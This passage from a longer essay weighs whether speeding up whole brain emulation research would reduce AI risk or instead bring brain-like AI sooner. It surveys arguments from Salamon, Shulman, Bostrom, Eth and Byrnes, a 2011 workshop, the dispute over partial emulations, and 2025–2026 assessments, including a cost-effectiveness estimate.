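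Chomanski considers the security of the emulations themselves. On the definition he adopts, a person is extremely vulnerable when she needs something that only one other party can supply and that party may withhold it at will. Having several independent suppliers makes her less vulnerable, so he favours competing institutions over a single central one. If a singleton controlled all computing, emulations would have no other supplier. But in the competitive market Shulman feared, an emulation might be unable to afford hardware from any of the many suppliers.

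## Would emulation research produce brain-like AI first, and should it be sped up?

Emulations can help or harm a later transition to AI only if they arrive before another kind of AGI does. Emulation research also helps people build brain-like AI, so Salamon asked which of the two it would speed up more, and by how much. She left both questions open.

Brain-like AI would probably gain more. To emulate a particular person, researchers need that person's wiring, the strengths of the synapses and the rules by which the neurons respond and change, all accurately enough for the emulation to remain the same person for years. To build a brain-like AI, engineers need only some of the principles that make brains good at learning. If neuroscientists understood nine-tenths of the machinery, they still could not emulate the person, but engineers could invent a substitute for the missing tenth and see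 whether the result worked. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, predicted that emulation efforts would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before they produced even a distorted, "human-ish" mind.

He also thought it would be undesirable to build neuromorphic AI first. He compared doing so to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers, because programmers who borrow from the brain can succeed without understanding what they have made. Neuromorphic AI would lack the human values of an emulation and be harder to understand than an AI designed from first principles.

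Shulman raised the same worry in his online comment of early 2010 and credited it to Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind that year. If scanning and neuroscience make powerful AI possible well before they make emulation possible, faster scanning would mostly bring AI sooner and make more of it brain-like. This was one of three reasons Shulman gave for doubting that work on emulation was the best use of extra effort, even if it would be better to have emulations first.

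Another consideration was that some preparations take longer than others. Perhaps nobody can rush the theory needed for safe AI, whereas governments could fairly quickly set up institutions to manage emulations. If so, the theory should get funding now. But emulation regulators might need decades to build political influence, in which case the institutions should get funding first.

Shulman's remaining reason was that even people with weak incentives will prepare for a technology they can see coming, so the few who plan decades ahead may do more good by working on whatever will arrive with less notice. *Intelligence explosion analysis draft 2 snippet 1*, a draft passage for the Institute's 2012 book chapter, suggests that emulation is more predictable than other kinds of AI because it is largely an engineering problem of scaling up microscopes and brain simulations. One reader objected that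 only the latest likely date is much more predictable, since a new technique could always bring emulation sooner. If the draft is right, Shulman's reasoning favours leaving emulation to others and working on AI.

### The 2011 workshop

In August 2011 Salamon thought that speeding up emulation was "at least worth investigating". A workshop after that year's Singularity Summit considered the idea and advised against it. The organisers used expert elicitation, a method of collecting and combining informed people's judgments. In the report that gave the 14% estimate for de novo AI, they also argued that neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation, and acknowledged many shortcomings in the design of the exercise.

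Timing settled the matter and was, according to the report, the most important tiebreaker. The group thought that work on emulation technology would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that having less time to prepare would lower the chance of a win.

One reader of the report did not see why brain-like AI should come first. He suggested that knowing how a neuron works leaves you about as far from brain-like AI as knowing how a transistor works leaves you from ordinary AI. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, while transistors came with no such example. That reply seems right, but it shows only that brain-like AI is easier than the comparison implies.

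Wei Dai asked whether the argument from timing also counted against speeding up de novo AI. Someone from the Institute agreed that it did, and said that Muehlhauser and Salamon explicitly recommend this in their 2012 chapter. The chapter's general advice was differential technological progress, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Dai concluded that parts of emulation research might still deserve support, just as the Institute supported some theoretical work within AI. He guessed that emulation offered more such opportunities.

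### When would a push do more good than harm?

Suppose a large grant for emulation research moves 2 percentage points of probability from "de novo AI first" to "emulations first". It also moves 6 points from "de novo AI first" to "neuromorphic AI first". Let the chance of a good outcome be 14% if de novo AI comes first, 30% if emulations do and 8% if neuromorphic AI does. The change in humanity's overall chance is then

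0.02 × (30 − 14) − 0.06 × (14 − 8) = 0.32 − 0.36 = −0.04 percentage points.

Only the 14% comes from the workshop, and the other numbers are invented. Small changes to any of them reverse the result:

| Assumption changed | Gain from emulation | Loss from neuromorphic AI | Net effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Good outcome after emulation: 33% instead of 30% | 0.38 | 0.36 | +0.02 |
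| Good outcome after neuromorphic AI: 9% instead of 8% | 0.32 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| Shift to neuromorphic AI: 5 points instead of 6 | 0.32 | 0.30 | +0.02 |

With the original chances of success, the grant helps only if it moves less than about 2.7 percentage points to neuromorphic AI for each point it moves to emulation. Nobody in 2011 could estimate that ratio well enough to know whether it was below 2.7. If earlier arrival also lowers the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, all four results are negative, so timing could decide the question for a group that was unsure about everything else.

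### Choosing tools that favour emulation

A funder could look for a tool that emulation researchers need and builders of brain-like AI do not, instead of funding emulation in general. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside a living brain at a scale smaller than a single cell. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought that researchers could manage with slices of dead brain and experiments on neurons in dishes. Eth doubted this because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, and cells may behave differently in a dish. An emulation has to capture those details, while someone building a brain-like AI can skip them if the general principles are clear enough.

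Eth supported speeding up emulation only if this did not raise the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first. His probes seem to fail that condition, because they would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with de novo AI. He answered that emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together because they are so similar, while de novo AI would probably arrive much earlier or much later. To use made-up dates, suppose neuromorphic AI is due in 2060 and emulation in 2062. If the probes sped up emulation by three years more than neuromorphic AI, emulation would come before neuromorphic AI. But if de novo AI is due in 2040, it would still come first even if neuromorphic AI arrived three years sooner.

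The argument is clever, but in that last case the probes do not help emulation arrive first either. They are valuable only if de novo AI is slow to arrive.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for the sake of AI safety, argued for more connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. In his rough division of the brain, the cortex and some other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits. He believes these include the circuits behind compassion and other social instincts. Building brain-like AI requires the learning algorithms, but making such an AI care about anyone requires understanding the instincts. He therefore hopes scientists will work out the instincts first, but thinks neuroscientists are working in the opposite order.

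A wiring map would help with the instincts because each of those circuits is wired for a particular job. It would reveal much less about how the cortex learns, since most of what it records there is the result of learning. Similarly, someone could have a trained AI model's parameters without knowing how its makers trained it.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne also argue for mapping the deep-brain circuits involved in reward, self-control and sociality, which existing maps leave out. They hope researchers can learn from these circuits how to design rewards that give AI systems desirable traits.

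Byrnes also thought that a complete human wiring map would improve emulation's chances if it were made before anyone understood the brain well enough to build brain-like AI. He thought emulation would still arrive after brain-like AI, but perhaps only slightly. With great secrecy and some luck, a project might then have a few years in which emulations were the only advanced machine minds. Even this could fail, he wrote, among other reasons because the wiring map omits chemical signals and gene activity, and a working emulation may need both.

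### The dispute over partial emulations

The question became more urgent once people expected AGI sooner. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* asked whether a concerted effort could achieve emulation soon enough to reduce the risk from AI. It set three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, the effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and it must not create other risks.

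A 2026 online essay argued that the last condition fails. Its author defines a partial brain emulation as software that captures any of the features that make human brains powerful, even if it is only an accurate long-term model of one neuron. Emulating a person takes many such pieces, and some are much harder to obtain than others because they lie deep in the brain or change over days instead of milliseconds. The author therefore argues that researchers will have useful pieces long before they can emulate a person, and that AI developers will train those pieces into something capable but not human. According to the essay, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

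The author considers several ways around this problem. One is to use machine learning to fill the gaps in what scientists can measure. But training favors whatever makes the model work, which may not be what the original brain did. The emulation might behave just like the original person for 30 seconds, then slowly become someone else as it learned by inhuman rules. Another option is to leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn. This would keep the learning algorithms away from AI companies, but the emulated person could not form memories or new ideas, and the author thinks they would be about as useful as a chatbot. The author also doubts that a secret project could last long enough to finish.

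A commenter objected that leaks hardly matter, since AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. The author answered that the usual plan for emulation assumes that a human brain can still do something important that AI cannot. If so, whoever puts that ability into a computer gives AI companies a chance to copy it. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to Salamon, whose case rested partly on emulations being people with familiar motives. An emulation no smarter than the best AI might still be worth having if people could trust it more.

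Byrnes agreed with the essay's main point, that emulation research is harmful by default, but defended connectomics. Laboratories have already published thousands of studies of the cortex, so he thought a map of a whole brain would add little danger. But the deep circuits contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and scientists carefully describe only about ten a year, so describing 2,000 would take two centuries.

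The essay's author was not persuaded, because an emulation project would also map the cortex, and anyone could use the map once it was published. The author also distrusted the tradeoff, because AI safety researchers had often accepted a little extra progress in AI in the hope of a large gain in safety, with bad results. Byrnes replied that researchers should require a large gain in safety in return for any extra progress in AI, but should not refuse every such tradeoff.

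If Byrnes is right that a wiring map reveals little about learning, connectomics is fairly safe, but for the same reason it leaves the hardest part of emulation undone. His argument supports mapping the brain to make AI safer, but only modestly supports trying to build emulations first.

### Emulation and AI by 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The total including people in overlapping fields is probably no more than 5,000.

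Scientists have not yet emulated a worm. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes the most advanced simulation of a whole organism, a model of the roundworm *C. elegans* that reproduces basic movements but cannot learn because its synapses are fixed. Scientists have had a complete wiring map of this worm for nearly 40 years. They completed one for the adult fruit fly in 2024 and do not yet have one for a mouse. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) reports that the company Eon Systems connected a model of a whole fly brain to a simulated body in March 2026, and it calls the result a whole-brain emulation. Emulating a whole fly remains out of reach by the memo's stricter standard.

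Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, has guessed that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, though he says this date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The largest gap is in knowledge of the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. Microscopes that can resolve a synapse work only on dead tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse again the next day. Eth had wanted his probes for much the same reason.

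AI companies built the leading systems without scanning brains. The basic idea of artificial neural networks came from biology, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that neuroscience contributed almost nothing to AI in the past five years. Shulman and Legg had feared that emulation research would help brain-like AI arrive first, but de novo AI moved far ahead of both emulation and brain-like AI. Most of the help now goes from AI to neuroscience, and Jain and Lichtman (2026), who work on brain mapping, expect AI to drive much of that field's further progress.

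This makes leakage look less important. An appendix to the memo, written with the AI model Claude, estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress and that the investment equals 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, or about 18 hours. The appendix's estimates range from a few hours to four days.

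The estimate averages over neuroscience research, most of which has been of little use to AI. A project that came close to emulating a person would have captured much more of what makes brains intelligent, so its leaks could be far more valuable to AI research. The appendix and the essay on partial emulations can both be right, because work funded by ordinary emulation grants achieves too little to leak much, but the danger grows as emulation research succeeds.

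### Is it the best use of effort?

The same memo also gives reasons to expect little benefit. Even if a superintelligent AI took over the research, it would have to wait for neurons to mature in the laboratory, test the method on mice and physically scan a human brain. The memo estimates that this would take about six months if everything goes well, and more realistically over a year. Salamon had mentioned a similar sequence in 2011, in which a partly controlled AGI builds emulations, which then build something more advanced. Everyone would have to wait while the AGI built the emulations.

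The emulations would not be very fast either. By the memo's calculations, each would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give researchers 20 subjective years instead of 4,000. Better chips and simpler models of neurons could improve on this, but the first emulations would lack most of the speed advantage she expected.

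The memo then estimates what the $100 million would achieve. It considers only a future in which governments have halted further AI development, because otherwise AI would overtake the emulations before they could help. The investment would bring emulations forward by about nine days, which the memo takes to raise the chance that they arrive before the halt collapses by 0.3 percentage points. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, and a 10% chance that such a halt is politically possible if they are. If emulations arrive in time, they reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is

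0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe.

Both of the 10% probabilities are guesses. Someone who put each at 50% would estimate a benefit 25 times as large. The memo concludes that $100 million for emulation is probably not cost-effective, but that a $10 million grant might be, because the first few million dollars would make the most difference in such a small field.
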